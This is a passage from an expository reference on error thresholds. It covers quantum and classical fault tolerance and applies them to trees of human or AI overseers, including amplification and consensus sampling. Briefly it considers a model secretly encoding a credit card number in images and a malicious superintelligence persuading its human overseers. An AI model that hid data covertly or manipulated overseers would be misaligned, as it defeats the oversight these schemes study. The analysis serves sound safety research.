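To compare two qubits, the machine makes both interact with a spare one and then measures only the spare. The result shows whether the two agree, but not whether they are 0 or 1, so the measurement preserves the combination. Peter Shor's nine-qubit code adds comparisons that detect errors in the sign between the two halves of the combination, making eight comparisons in all.

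The comparisons also correct drift, in which a qubit rotates slightly. Measuring the spare qubit usually removes the rotation. Otherwise, it turns the rotation into a complete flip, which the machine can detect and undo. The machine therefore has to handle only a short list of definite errors instead of a continuous range.

### Nesting the codes

The gates that make the comparisons can fail too. Fault-tolerant design arranges them so that one fault can't spread into several errors in the same group of qubits. If the code can correct one error per group, an encoded gate goes wrong only if there are at least two faults in total across the gate and the rounds of correction before and after it.

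If each part fails with probability p and there are A pairs of parts, the probability that both parts of some pair fail is at most Ap². This is smaller than p whenever p is below 1/A. An encoded gate with 140 parts, for example, has 9,730 pairs, so the threshold, 1/A, is about 0.01%.

The encoded machine behaves like a new machine whose gates fail with probability at most Ap². We can therefore encode it again in the same way, which gives a failure probability of at most A(Ap²)². After j levels, the bound is

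(1/A)(Ap)^(2^j).

With A at 10,000, the results depend strongly on which side of the threshold p lies.

| Physical error rate p | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.005% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.02% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 × 10⁻² | No guarantee |

Nesting also avoids the error floor of ε that limited von Neumann's tripling scheme. The second level corrects errors using encoded gates from the first, so the correcting gates become more reliable along with the rest of the circuit.

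*Fault-tolerance threshold for a distance-three quantum code* (Reichardt, 2005) recounts the theorem's history. In 1996 Shor showed how to compute with faulty quantum gates, but his method needed larger codes for longer computations, and the error rate it could tolerate shrank slowly as the computation grew. Several groups then independently realised that nesting one small code inside itself makes the tolerable error rate independent of the computation's length. They included Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, Alexei Kitaev, and Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek. Aharonov and Ben-Or's proof required codes that correct at least two errors. Reichardt extended the result to a seven-qubit code that corrects only one, as did another group at about the same time.

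Gottesman (2026) stresses in *Surviving as a Quantum Computer in a Classical World* that the threshold doesn't depend on the computation. Once the parts are good enough, a bigger problem requires more of them but not better ones. The simple model of a deliberation tree lacks this property, because each extra level requires more accurate overseers.

In theory, the number of parts needed per gate grows slowly with the computation's length. Each new level squares Ap, so the number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of that length. In the example, each level multiplies the number of parts by up to 140, so the total per gate grows roughly as the seventh power of the logarithm of the length, compared with the first power in von Neumann's multiplexing. In practice, the overhead is large. Gottesman estimates that even relatively efficient schemes need hundreds to tens of thousands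 of physical qubits for each encoded one, though a scheme tailored to a particular computation might need only a few dozen.

The threshold's value is also much less certain than its existence. Reichardt could prove a threshold of only 6.75 × 10⁻⁶ for the seven-qubit code. For the best-performing method that Gottesman describes, simulations suggest a threshold of about 3%, while the best proof guarantees only 0.1%. He thinks the simulations are probably closer to the truth. The proofs give lower figures partly because they allow for the most damaging errors possible, whereas simulations usually draw errors at random.

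### Which faults the proof allows

Even if the physical parts fail independently, the encoded gates don't fail quite independently, because neighbouring gates share a round of correction and faults in that round can affect both. The proof therefore relies on a weaker condition than independence. For any particular set of r parts, the probability that all of them fail must be at most p^r.

Within that limit, the faults can be as harmful as possible. Gottesman imagines an adversary who decides what every faulty part does and coordinates the faults to cause the most damage. But the adversary can't make large sets of parts fail together more often than the condition permits.

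Overseers could easily break this condition. If each fails 1% of the time, the condition requires the probability that ten particular overseers all fail to be at most 10⁻²⁰. But if one question in a thousand misleads all ten, that probability is at least 10⁻³. How fast the probability falls as the group grows matters more than the exact numbers. Gottesman points out that if it fell only as a power of the group's size, there would be a small but real chance of every qubit failing at once, and no code could recover from that.

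A small bias that all the gates share is less dangerous. Other researchers have extended the theorem to certain systematic errors, such as a gate that always rotates its qubit slightly too far. A shared weakness therefore doesn't by itself prevent reliable computation, as long as it does little damage each time it acts.

The theorem also assumes that the machine can correct many qubits in parallel, because qubits deteriorate even when idle. Correction uses up spare qubits, and the machine has to prepare fresh ones throughout the computation because spares prepared at the start would pick up errors before use. The theorem also assumes that errors don't permanently remove qubits.

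Ordinary computation has similar requirements. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, observes that stored information decays everywhere in a noisy machine and needs active maintenance. He also objects to von Neumann's assumption that the intricate wiring in such designs never fails. A large machine would need some very long wires, and long wires are unreliable.

Gács instead built his computer from a row of simple identical cells, each connected only to its neighbours. He grouped the cells into blocks, and the blocks into larger blocks, with a program that keeps repairing this organisation as errors damage it. A simpler rule, in which each cell copies the majority of itself and its two neighbours, corrects a single wrong cell but not two side by side, because each keeps the other wrong. Such islands of error accumulate until the stored message is lost. Gács's construction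 is very complicated, but it proves that a machine can protect its own error-correcting structure. A deliberation tree would need something similar, because its overseers decide its structure as they go by choosing which questions to ask.

### A threshold in the laboratory

For years, no experiment had clearly crossed the quantum threshold. Google Quantum AI and collaborators reported doing so in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (*Nature*, December 2024). They used a surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid and compares neighbouring ones.

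A surface code becomes stronger as its grid grows, so it needs no nesting. Its size is its distance d, and a code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 qubits. If p is the physical error rate and p_th the threshold, the error rate of the encoded qubit is roughly proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2).

Increasing d by two should therefore divide the error by about p_th/p, which lowers the error if p is below the threshold and raises it if p is above. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on assumptions about the noise.

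Google's team compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. Each increase of two in distance divided the error rate by 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits and failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. It preserved its information for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. When the team deliberately added errors, the advantage of larger codes shrank and then reversed, as the theory predicts.

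The experiment tested only memory, not computation. Many applications need error rates below 10⁻¹⁰. If every increase in distance kept dividing the error by 2.14, reaching that level would take a code of distance 51, with about 5,200 physical qubits for one encoded qubit. The experiment also relied on ordinary computers to work out from the comparisons which errors had occurred. Those computers almost never fail compared with qubits, so the hardest part of the correction was done by very reliable components, which a deliberation tree may not have.

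To look for rarer problems, the team used a simpler repetition code, which protects against only one type of error at a time but reaches very low error rates with few qubits. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two in distance divided the error rate by 8.4. The improvement slowed beyond distance 15, and the error rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. If the earlier pace had continued, going from distance 11 to 29 would have divided the error rate by about 200 million.

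The cause was correlated errors. In 20 billion cycles over 5.5 hours, the processor had six large bursts of errors, about one an hour. Each affected a neighbourhood of roughly 30 qubits and faded within about a millisecond. The team didn't know what caused them. On an earlier chip, a different kind of burst had occurred about every ten seconds and kept the error above about 10⁻⁶. The team credited a hardware change with preventing those. Adding more qubits hadn't solved the problem in either case.

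Milder correlated errors also did damage out of proportion to their number. Qubits sometimes "leak" into states other than 0 and 1, which can cause further errors nearby and in later cycles. Clearing the leaked states after every cycle reduced the rate of detected errors by only 12% but improved the suppression factor by 35%. The researchers estimated that leakage and unwanted interactions between qubits made up 17% of the processor's error budget, and expected that share to matter more as ordinary errors became rarer.

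Google's surface-code experiment is no longer the only one to operate below threshold. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) cites another, which used only microwaves to suppress leakage.

### Conditions that a deliberation tree would have to meet

Neither the classical nor the quantum theorems were written with people in mind. To apply them to a deliberation tree, we would need the following to be true, at least approximately:

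- Every overseer errs less often than some fixed threshold, and questions deeper in a larger tree are no harder to answer correctly.
- The probability that a particular group of overseers all fail falls exponentially with the size of the group.
- Each question has one right answer out of a limited set, so that it is clear when two answers agree. The set can have more than two members, a case that *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) studies.
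- Correcting an answer is a small, fixed task that removes more errors than it adds, and whoever does it needn't already know the right answer.
- The information that enters at the leaves is correct. In a formula the inputs are given, whereas the overseers at the bottom of a tree have to supply answers from their own judgment.
- The plan for splitting the question would give the right answer if nobody made a mistake, and mistakes don't alter the plan.
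- Fresh overseers, unaffected by earlier errors, are available throughout, and enough of them can work in parallel.

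## Does a deliberation tree have an error threshold?

A deliberation tree would have an error threshold if overseers behaved like logic gates. For a tree that asks five subquestions per node, the threshold would be an error rate of about 1.7%. This figure and the other tree thresholds below are this reference's own calculations, which adapt von Neumann's method. They keep the simple model's assumptions that overseers err independently and equally often on all questions, and that one wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it. They also assume that every question has one right answer. The thresholds therefore describe an ideal tree and don't predict how often an actual one would fail.

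### Three subtrees for every subquestion

Let η be the output error of a subtree, and η′ the output error of a tree one level taller. The overseer at the top asks b subquestions, each of which comes back wrong with probability η, and then errs with probability ε even if all the replies are right. The chance that something goes wrong is at most the sum of these chances:

η′ ≤ ε + bη.

With two or more subquestions per node, this bound grows at every level for any ε above zero. This compounding made the 156-node tree fail 79% of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) works out a harsher case in which each node has three subquestions, leaves are right 55% of the time, and combining steps are right 90% of the time. The answer at the top is right 15% of the time with one level below it, 0.3% with two, and less than once in ten million with three.

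Now suppose we send each subquestion to three separate subtrees, and a machine passes on whatever answer at least two of them give. The overseer gets a wrong reply only if two or more of the three subtrees fail, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. This is less than 3η², so

η′ ≤ ε + 3bη².

When η is small, its square is much smaller, and the growth can stop. It stops where η = ε + 3bη², a quadratic equation whose smaller solution is

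η = (1 − √(1 − 12bε)) / (6b).

If ε is greater than 1/(12b), the quantity under the root is negative and there is no stable point. With five subquestions per node, the limit is 1/60, or 1.67%. A tree exactly at the limit settles at an output error of 3.33%, twice the error rate of a single overseer.

The table gives the resulting upper bounds on the output error for five subquestions per node.

| Levels below the root | ε = 1% | ε = 1.5% | ε = 2% |
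|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 34% |
| No limit | 1.2% | 2.3% | No guarantee |

Using exact probabilities instead of sums raises the threshold slightly, to 1.75%, and delays the collapse at 2% by a few levels.

A tree above the threshold can still be useful if it is shallow. With overseers who err 2% of the time, the output error is only about 4% at five levels, and a five-level tree of this kind splits the original question into 3,125 pieces. Very tall trees may not be worth building anyway. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models trees of AI agents that summarise findings and pass them up, losing some at every level. In this model, the best number of tiers rises slowly, from two for a task with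 a hundred findings to five for a task with a hundred million. For trees of that height, the size of the error at the fifth level matters more than whether it would eventually grow out of control in a taller tree.

The leaf overseers also have to be accurate enough. When ε is 1%, the quadratic has a second solution at about 5.4%, and the guarantee holds only if the leaves are wrong less often than that. If they were wrong 6% of the time, the bound would rise to 6.4% at the next level and keep rising, even with much better overseers everywhere else. Leaf overseers answer from their own knowledge, without subanswers, so a designer can't assume they will be the most accurate part of the tree.

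More copies would raise the limit. With five subtrees per subquestion, a wrong reply requires three failures, and the limit for five subquestions rises to 5.4%. With seven subtrees it is 8.4%. As the number of copies grows, the limit approaches 50%, far above the 1/6 that applies to von Neumann's three-input majority organs, because the votes here are counted without error. Perfect counting also removes the error floor at the root. Three complete trees that are each wrong 1.2% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 0.045% of the time.

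### Voters who make mistakes

A machine can count votes on how many grams of salt dissolve in a litre. It can't easily tell whether three assessments of a transit plan agree, so a person, or a model imitating one, may have to read the answers and decide. Suppose that this voter has the same error rate ε as the other overseers. Each reply is then wrong with probability at most ε + 3η², and since b such replies reach the overseer above,

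η′ ≤ (b + 1)ε + 3bη².

The limit falls to 1/(12b(b + 1)). For five subquestions, it is 1/360, or 0.28%. An error rate of 1%, which was easily tolerable with a machine vote, is more than three times the limit. At 0.2%, the tree is still stable, but its output error settles at 1.6%, eight times the error rate of the people in it.

With three subquestions per node, the tree has the same structure as von Neumann's tripling scheme, in which a noisy majority organ feeds each input of a three-input organ. The simplified formula gives a limit of 0.69%, while von Neumann got 0.73% because he kept some small terms that the formula drops.

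Comparing three answers may be easier than producing one, in which case voters would err less often than other overseers. If v is the voter's error rate, the condition for stability is

ε + bv ≤ 1/(12b).

Each judgment depends on b votes, so the voter's error rate counts b times. With five subquestions per node and overseers who err 1% of the time, voters can err only about 0.13% of the time. A designer with a limited number of careful people should therefore make them voters.

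Alternatively, the overseer who asked the questions could read all three replies to each one and skip the separate vote. The limit then returns to 1.67%, provided that reading fifteen replies instead of five doesn't cause more mistakes. It probably would for people working under a time limit.

### How often do overseers err?

Measured error rates for AI agents suggest that three copies would often be too few. Rong He analysed 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems and estimated that about 6% of the briefs one agent gave another were misunderstood. If each misunderstanding counted as an overseer's error, misunderstandings alone would push the error rate above the 1.67% limit for three subtrees and the 5.4% limit for five. The true error rate is probably lower. The estimate depends mostly on data from one framework, runs that go wrong tend to involve more briefs, and an agent that misunderstands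 its task may still return something usable.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, measured a similar rate on a task with no room for interpretation. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, do a chain of multiplications and additions on numbers of up to sixteen digits, and it got 4.9% of the steps wrong. This is just below the limit for five subtrees. They also found that the error rate varied sharply between steps, so a single ε describes even arithmetic poorly. If most of the errors fall on a few steps where the model is usually wrong, a vote helps less than it would with the same number of errors spread evenly.

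Overseers who notice that they can't answer are much easier to work with. Suppose that every failure is an abstention and that every answer an overseer does give is right. Then one answer out of three is enough, and the overseer above lacks a reply only if all three subtrees abstain:

η′ ≤ ε + bη³.

For five subquestions per node, the limit is now about 17%, ten times the limit for wrong answers.

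Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, prove that a threshold exists for a more general network with failures of this kind. Some agents each judge one yes-or-no claim, such as whether a step in a proof is valid, and others check small groups of claims jointly. In a proof, if a check on a group of steps passes, every step in the group is valid. If it fails, the agents can blame a particular step only once they know that all the others are valid. An agent may abstain, a check may return nothing, and a message may get lost, but whatever arrives is true. They show how to calculate what fraction of the claims remains unresolved in a very large network and which of the three kinds of failure is most worth reducing.

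Their theory comes closer to a threshold theorem for AI agents than a calculation about tripled subtrees does, but it leaves out agents that confidently give wrong answers. It therefore applies mainly to systems built around proof checkers and software tests. It doesn't cover, for example, an overseer judging a transit plan, who will sometimes be wrong without knowing it.

### Why more branches hurt when more inputs help

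The exact threshold for majority gates rises with the number of inputs, from 16.7% with three inputs to 29.7% with nine, but the limits for a deliberation tree fall as the number of subquestions grows.

| Subquestions per node | Limit with a machine vote | Limit with an equally fallible voter | Judgments needed, for N without voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.17% | 1.39% | N^2.58 |
| 3 | 2.78% | 0.69% | N^2 |
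| 5 | 1.67% | 0.28% | N^1.68 |
| 10 | 0.83% | 0.08% | N^1.48 |

Rong He attributes the difference to what a node's children do. The inputs to a majority gate are copies of the same value, so adding inputs helps outvote errors. An agent's children work on different subtasks, and the parent needs all of them, so each additional child is another way to fail.

A tree with voting has both kinds of children. An overseer that assigns three subtrees to each of five subquestions uses fifteen subtrees. If all fifteen answered the same question, the majority would be wrong only if at least eight failed. When they are divided among five questions, the reply is wrong whenever two subtrees fail on the same question. The limit rises with the number of copies per question and falls with the number of questions.

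Narrow trees are taller, so splitting every question in two has a drawback even if it seems safest. A tree with about a thousand leaves has three levels if each node has ten subquestions, and ten levels if each has two. Each level triples the number of subtrees again, so the narrow tree needs far more judgments, as the last column shows. The subject matter also limits how low the branching factor can be. An overseer who must weigh the cost, ridership and risks of a transit plan can't leave out the risks to reduce the number of subquestions.

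### What the copies cost

In a tree of d levels with b subquestions per question, tripling every subtree multiplies the number of leaves by 3^d, from N = b^d to (3b)^d, which equals N^(1 + log 3/log b). With five subquestions per question, the exponent is 1.68. The 156-node tree grows to 3,616 judgments, and a five-level tree grows from 3,906 to about 814,000. This is the same tripling von Neumann used, and the overhead again grows exponentially with depth.

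Von Neumann needed separate copies of everything below a vote because his voting organs were noisy. After a noisy vote, any single line is wrong with probability at least ε, so he couldn't safely feed it to several organs. If a machine counts the votes perfectly, several overseers can share the result. So we can give the same subanswers to several overseers, have each combine them separately, and pass the majority's answer up, without repeating whole subtrees.

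With overseers who err 1% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about one time in 100,000. Putting five overseers at each of the 156 nodes takes 780 judgments and gives an output error of about 0.15%. Tripling the subtrees instead takes more than four times as many judgments and gives an output error eight times as high. Even overseers who err 10% of the time would be good enough with fifteen at each node, which would give an output error of about 0.5%.

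With a fixed number of overseers per node, the output error under this method has no stable point and keeps growing with the tree. With three per node, it is about 4.5% for 156 nodes and 21% for 781. But each additional pair of overseers makes a wrong majority many times rarer, so the number per node only has to grow with the logarithm of N to keep the error bounded. The total number of overseers is then on the order of N log N, the same order as for von Neumann's multiplexing.

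Zhao and colleagues prove a matching result for chains. If a model samples several answers at each step, commits to one and gets no feedback on whether it was right, n steps take on the order of n log n calls. They construct a family of tasks for which no strategy of this kind can do better, because a wrong choice leads to later steps that look the same as those on the correct path. A perfect checker removes the log n factor. If a model errs 5% of the time and a check takes as much compute as an answer, the whole chain takes about as much compute as 2.1n answers, regardless of its length or how reliable it has to be.

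Imperfect checks can also replace votes. Aksu considers a check that passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A right answer is four times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so each pass quadruples the odds that the answer is right. In a tree with three subquestions per node and four levels, which has 121 nodes, an output error of 1% requires each node to err less than once in 12,100 times. If the overseer starts out right 55% of the time, this takes seven checks per answer. Any check that passes right answers more often than wrong ones will work if it is repeated often enough, so the threshold for checks of this kind is as low as it could be.

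The seven checks have to make their mistakes independently, though. A right answer also passes all seven only 21% of the time, so an overseer would need about nine attempts at each question, on average, to get one that passes. Checking takes much less work where right answers always pass, as valid proofs do in a proof checker.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that corrects errors at every step. It splits a task into the smallest possible subtasks, takes a vote on each one, and discards model outputs whose form suggests an error.

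Voting at each node requires the overseers there to use the same subquestions. If they split the question differently, they can't share subanswers, and each needs a separate subtree. If they all accept one person's split, they won't discover by voting that it left out something important. Separate subtrees take a lot of work, but they protect against a bad choice of subquestions as well as a wrong answer. As a compromise that takes less work, several overseers could propose subquestions, vote on the proposals, and then share the answers.

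### Reusing answers

Many branches of a large tree will depend on the same answers. Forecasts of ridership, revenue and crowding all depend on how many people ride now, and computing that number once and storing it can save many model calls. Zhao and colleagues analyse a task with two chains of n steps each, in which the second chain uses the results of the first in a scrambled order. The number of model calls is proportional to n if there is room to store all n results. When there is much less room, the model has to keep recomputing results it has lost, and halving the room roughly doubles the number of calls.

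Reusing answers groups errors together without changing the average number of wrong subanswers. If overseers answer 1,000 subquestions separately and err 1% of the time, they will give about ten wrong answers, scattered across the tree. If 100 stored answers serve ten branches each, the average is still ten wrong subanswers, but they come in groups of ten. Three subtrees that rely on the same stored error will all be wrong, and a vote among them will return the wrong answer.

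A stored error can also spread through inference. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) studies a program that sends yes-or-no questions to a fallible source, keeps each answer fixed, and infers other answers from it. The paper defines the "single-error damage" of a question as the expected number of wrong final answers when the source errs on that question alone. The same measure could be used in a deliberation tree to identify which stored answers deserve more checking. The tree works out each stored answer only once, so it is practical to have five or ten overseers vote on one that a hundred branches will use.

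Distillation takes reuse much further. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes a loop in which the human in each round works with many copies of a single model, so nobody has to run the tree below. If the human asks five subquestions and makes three calls for each, that takes fifteen calls to the current model, no matter how tall a tree the model represents.

But all three calls go to the same model. The vote helps if the model makes occasional random errors, though if it has learned a wrong answer, it will give that answer all three times, and so will every other copy in the tree.

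Training three models separately would restore some independence, but only for one round. Suppose that each new model learns from overseers who consult all three of the old ones and ask the same subquestions. Whenever two of the old models are wrong about a subquestion, all three new models learn from the same mistake. If s is the probability that a majority of the current models is wrong, then after the next round

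s′ ≤ bs + 3ε².

The error grows about b-fold per round, as it did without voting, but it starts from 3ε² instead of ε. With ε at 1% and five subquestions, the error rises from 0.03% to 0.18%, 0.9% and then 4.7%. Tripling the number of models allows two or three more rounds, depending on how much error is acceptable. After that, the developers need more models or a new source of correction.

Training can remove some errors. Christiano noted that if an overseer's ratings of a model's actions fail at random 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by only about 0.01. A model that maximises its average reward will still avoid very bad actions. But a model that imitated the overseer perfectly would reproduce the failures at the same 1% rate.

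### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano described reliability amplification, his method for reducing errors. He treated the original agent as a random draw that behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε. A group of copies should be about as capable as one agent but fail with probability much lower than ε. This definition covers only agents that go bad by chance, so it excludes questions that would mislead every copy.

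To make a decision, the group draws three agents independently and lets them talk for a while. Each agent proposes an action, then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are good, so is the outcome. Two or three are bad with probability about 3ε², and Christiano accepted that the group may fail in that case. Whether the method helps therefore depends on what happens when exactly one agent is bad, which has probability about 3ε. If the group chose a proposal at random, it would adopt the bad one a third of the time and fail with probability ε, no better than one agent alone. The group does better than one agent only if the good agents can recognise each other, or each other's good proposals, better than chance.

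Let r be the probability that a single bad agent gets its way. The group then fails with probability of about

3rε + 3ε².

For agents that fail 1% of the time, this is about 1% if r is one third, 0.33% if r is one tenth, and 0.03% if the good agents always prevail. The error falls from ε to the order of ε², as it does in a majority organ, only if the good agents always prevail. Christiano called this reduction roughly the best case and expected that the improvement would more often be a constant factor.

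In a tree, a constant factor may not be enough. If groups like this one vote on the three answers to each subquestion, the recursion becomes

η′ ≤ ε + 3brη + 3bη²,

which has a stable point only if 3br is less than 1 and ε is at most (1 − 3br)²/(12b). With five subquestions per node, a bad answer must win against two good ones less than once in fifteen times. If it wins once in thirty times, overseers can err at most 0.42% of the time, a quarter of the limit for a perfect vote. A group that cuts the error threefold would be a success on a single question and still couldn't stop errors from growing in this tree.

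Christiano listed several obstacles to treating a discussion as redundant computation. One is that a good agent has to recognise a good answer that differs from its own, which a majority gate doesn't have to do.

### Trading capability for reliability

Voting doesn't make the group more capable, and Christiano expected it to make the group somewhat less so. The designer therefore has to alternate voting with capability amplification, which makes the system more capable but less reliable. The question is whether capability and reliability can both improve over a full cycle.

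He thought that this was almost guaranteed if capability amplification multiplies the failure probability by at most a constant, and reliability amplification reduces it by more than any constant factor once it is small enough, as a step from ε to ε² does. Some fixed number of capability rounds will then make up for the capability lost in one reliability round. Those capability rounds together multiply the failure probability by at most a constant factor, and if the probability was small enough at the start, the reliability round more than reverses the increase.

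For example, suppose that a capability round combines ten decisions and multiplies the failure probability by ten, and that a reliability round turns ε into 3ε². One round of each turns ε into

3(10ε)² = 300ε².

This is an improvement only if ε is below 1/300. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time, its failure rate rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. If it fails 1% of the time, the rate rises to 10% and then falls to about 3%, so the agent ends the cycle less reliable than it began. If voting reduces capability so much that two capability rounds are needed to make up for it, the limit falls to 1/30,000.

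This is an error threshold for the whole training process. Christiano later remarked that reliability amplification is possible only when the initial system is sufficiently reliable. An agent whose error rate starts above the threshold becomes less reliable with every cycle.

If reliability amplification only divides the failure probability by a constant factor R, the balance is more delicate. Let Δ be the capability that a reliability round costs. Let a capability round add Δ′ to capability and multiply the failure probability by R′. Christiano's condition for improving both is

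Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. Suppose a capability round adds three points of capability and makes failure ten times as likely, while a reliability round removes four points and makes failure a hundred times less likely. Two capability rounds and one reliability round then leave the failure probability unchanged and gain two points. If the reliability round removed seven points, the same cycle would lose one point.

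Nobody has a scale for measuring Δ and Δ′, so the inequality is a guide to what to look for but can't yet be used to settle whether the method works. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some procedure would satisfy it. He also expected the failure probability to have a minimum, set by how reliable the human and the learning procedure are. He wrote that if reliability amplification worked badly, cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

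## What does error correction need that a deliberating group may lack?

Even if overseers err rarely and independently, they differ from logic gates in ways that could stop a vote from working. Christiano listed several such differences and warned that reliability amplification would be impossible if formalised exactly as he had stated it.

### Many good answers

Redundant computation works because all the copies that run correctly give the same result. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent that picks among the 100 at random, so it is wrong 1% of the time. If three copies answer, they give three different answers 97% of the time, and no answer has a majority. When two copies do match, they match on the bad answer 1% of the time, so a match is no evidence that an answer is good. A thousand copies wouldn't help, because each answer, including the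 bad one, would get about ten votes. Unless copies with good answers can recognise other good answers, nothing can bring the error rate below 1%.

Having many possible wrong answers is much less of a problem. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* extends von Neumann's analysis to wires that carry any of q values. Each wire has one correct value, and a faulty gate is equally likely to output any of the wrong values. A voting gate outputs the most common of its inputs, or copies the first one if they all differ.

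With three inputs, repeated voting can recover the right value from any signal in which it is the most common, however small its lead, if gates err less often than

(q − 1) / (q(q + 1)).

For signals that start out right more than half the time, voting keeps working up to a higher limit:

(q − 1) / (5q − 4).

| Possible values | Limit for any lead | Limit for signals right more than half the time | Limit for very large votes |
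|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 18.2% | 67% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 19.0% | 80% |
| 11 | 7.6% | 19.6% | 91% |
| 101 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 99% |

The limit for small leads falls because three weak signals with 101 possible values seldom match. A perfect vote increases a small lead by only 1%, and a little noise in the gate cancels that gain. For stronger signals, the limit rises towards 20% because two wrong inputs rarely match. When the number of values is prime, as in the table, gates can also compute reliably up to the lower of the two limits.

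In a very large vote, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. The figures in the last column therefore depend on errors being spread evenly across the wrong answers. If a share c of all errors falls on the same wrong answer, the limit on the error rate becomes 1/(1 + c), which is 67% when c is one half and 50% when c is 1. People who misunderstand a question may well misunderstand it in the same way, which would put c close to 1.

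A spare value can also be used to signal an error. Two-input gates that carry only 0 and 1 tolerate an error rate of up to 8.9%. If they can also output "error", the limit rises to 16.7%. The correcting gate outputs the shared value if its inputs match, and "error" if one is 0 and the other is 1. If only one input is "error", it outputs the other input. An overseer who receives two conflicting answers could likewise report the conflict instead of choosing between them. But the overseer has to know that the answers conflict, and two different transit plans may both be good.

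### Agreement without matching answers

Christiano's approval vote can work in the 99-to-1 case if a copy can tell that someone else's answer is good, but the vote is only as reliable as that judgment.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for AI models that doesn't require them to judge each other's answers. It uses the fact that a language model can calculate how likely it was to produce any given text. Suppose there are k models, of which at least s are safe, but nobody knows which. The procedure has three steps:

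1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Ask every model how probable that answer was. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
3. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

For example, with three models, two of them safe, the procedure accepts an answer 71% of the time if the models give it probabilities of 2%, 1.8% and 0%. It accepts an answer only about 0.06% of the time if one model gives it 50% and the other two give it 0.01% each. The procedure therefore rarely accepts an answer that only one model is likely to produce.

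The procedure's chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, whatever the other models do. How often it abstains depends on how much the safe models' likely answers overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, it abstains at most 35% of the time if R is 10, and at most 4% if R is 30.

This procedure doesn't solve Christiano's impossible case. If each of the three models would give any of the 100 answers with equal probability, they all assign the same probability to every answer, including the bad one. The procedure therefore accepts the first answer it draws, which is bad 1% of the time. If each model instead always gives one fixed answer, their answers usually differ and the procedure abstains. It protects against one faulty model, but not against a small chance of error that all the models share.

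In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the procedure never returned one of those pictures, and with R at 4 it never abstained. However, the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. Separately trained language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. Overlap is likely to be larger for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. A deliberation tree using this method should therefore ask narrow questions. It also needs models as overseers, since a person can't say how likely they were to write a particular paragraph.

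### Plans that only one person understands

In a circuit, the next gate uses only a wire's value, but a person's decision may make sense only as part of a plan. Christiano considers three agents who have to take a series of actions, each with their own vision of how to proceed. They propose three different first steps, and the group picks one. The group then depends on the agent who proposed that step. If that agent later fails, the other two can't carry on because they don't have the vision behind it.

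In the transit case, one planner might propose buying land by the river because a tram depot will have to go there in four years. The others would have started with bus lanes. Once the city has bought the land, the planners can hardly vote as equals on the next step, since only one of them knows what the land is for. If that planner errs in 1% of decisions and nine more decisions depend on the plan, the chance of at least one error in those nine is about 8.6%, roughly what it would be without voting.

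According to Christiano, the agents must be able to build a consensus version of any private state that one of them could have developed, so that any of them could continue from it. It would also be enough if every pair of agents could do this, as long as the third could settle disputes between them after a later failure. He didn't give a procedure for either.

Overseers in a tree can share a plan by writing it down, and they already share much of it through their written questions and answers. Christiano also considers a stronger form of HCH in which the people can send each other messages and use a shared memory. But a planner's sense that a route "won't work" may rest on years of experience that can't be written down. Shared notes also spread mistakes, just as stored answers do.

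Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to several rounds of interaction. The method compares the probabilities of single answers, but a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look ordinary.

### One persuasive participant

A faulty gate can only put the wrong value on its own output wire. In the quantum threshold proof, an adversary may choose the most damaging faults, but the remaining gates still work as designed. Overseers who discuss their answers can change each other's minds, so one bad participant can corrupt the others.

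Christiano's method needs participants of roughly equal ability. He thinks any scheme would probably fail if an agent is a friendly human most of the time but occasionally a malicious superintelligence. A superintelligence in a discussion with two humans is likely to lead them to the conclusion it wants.

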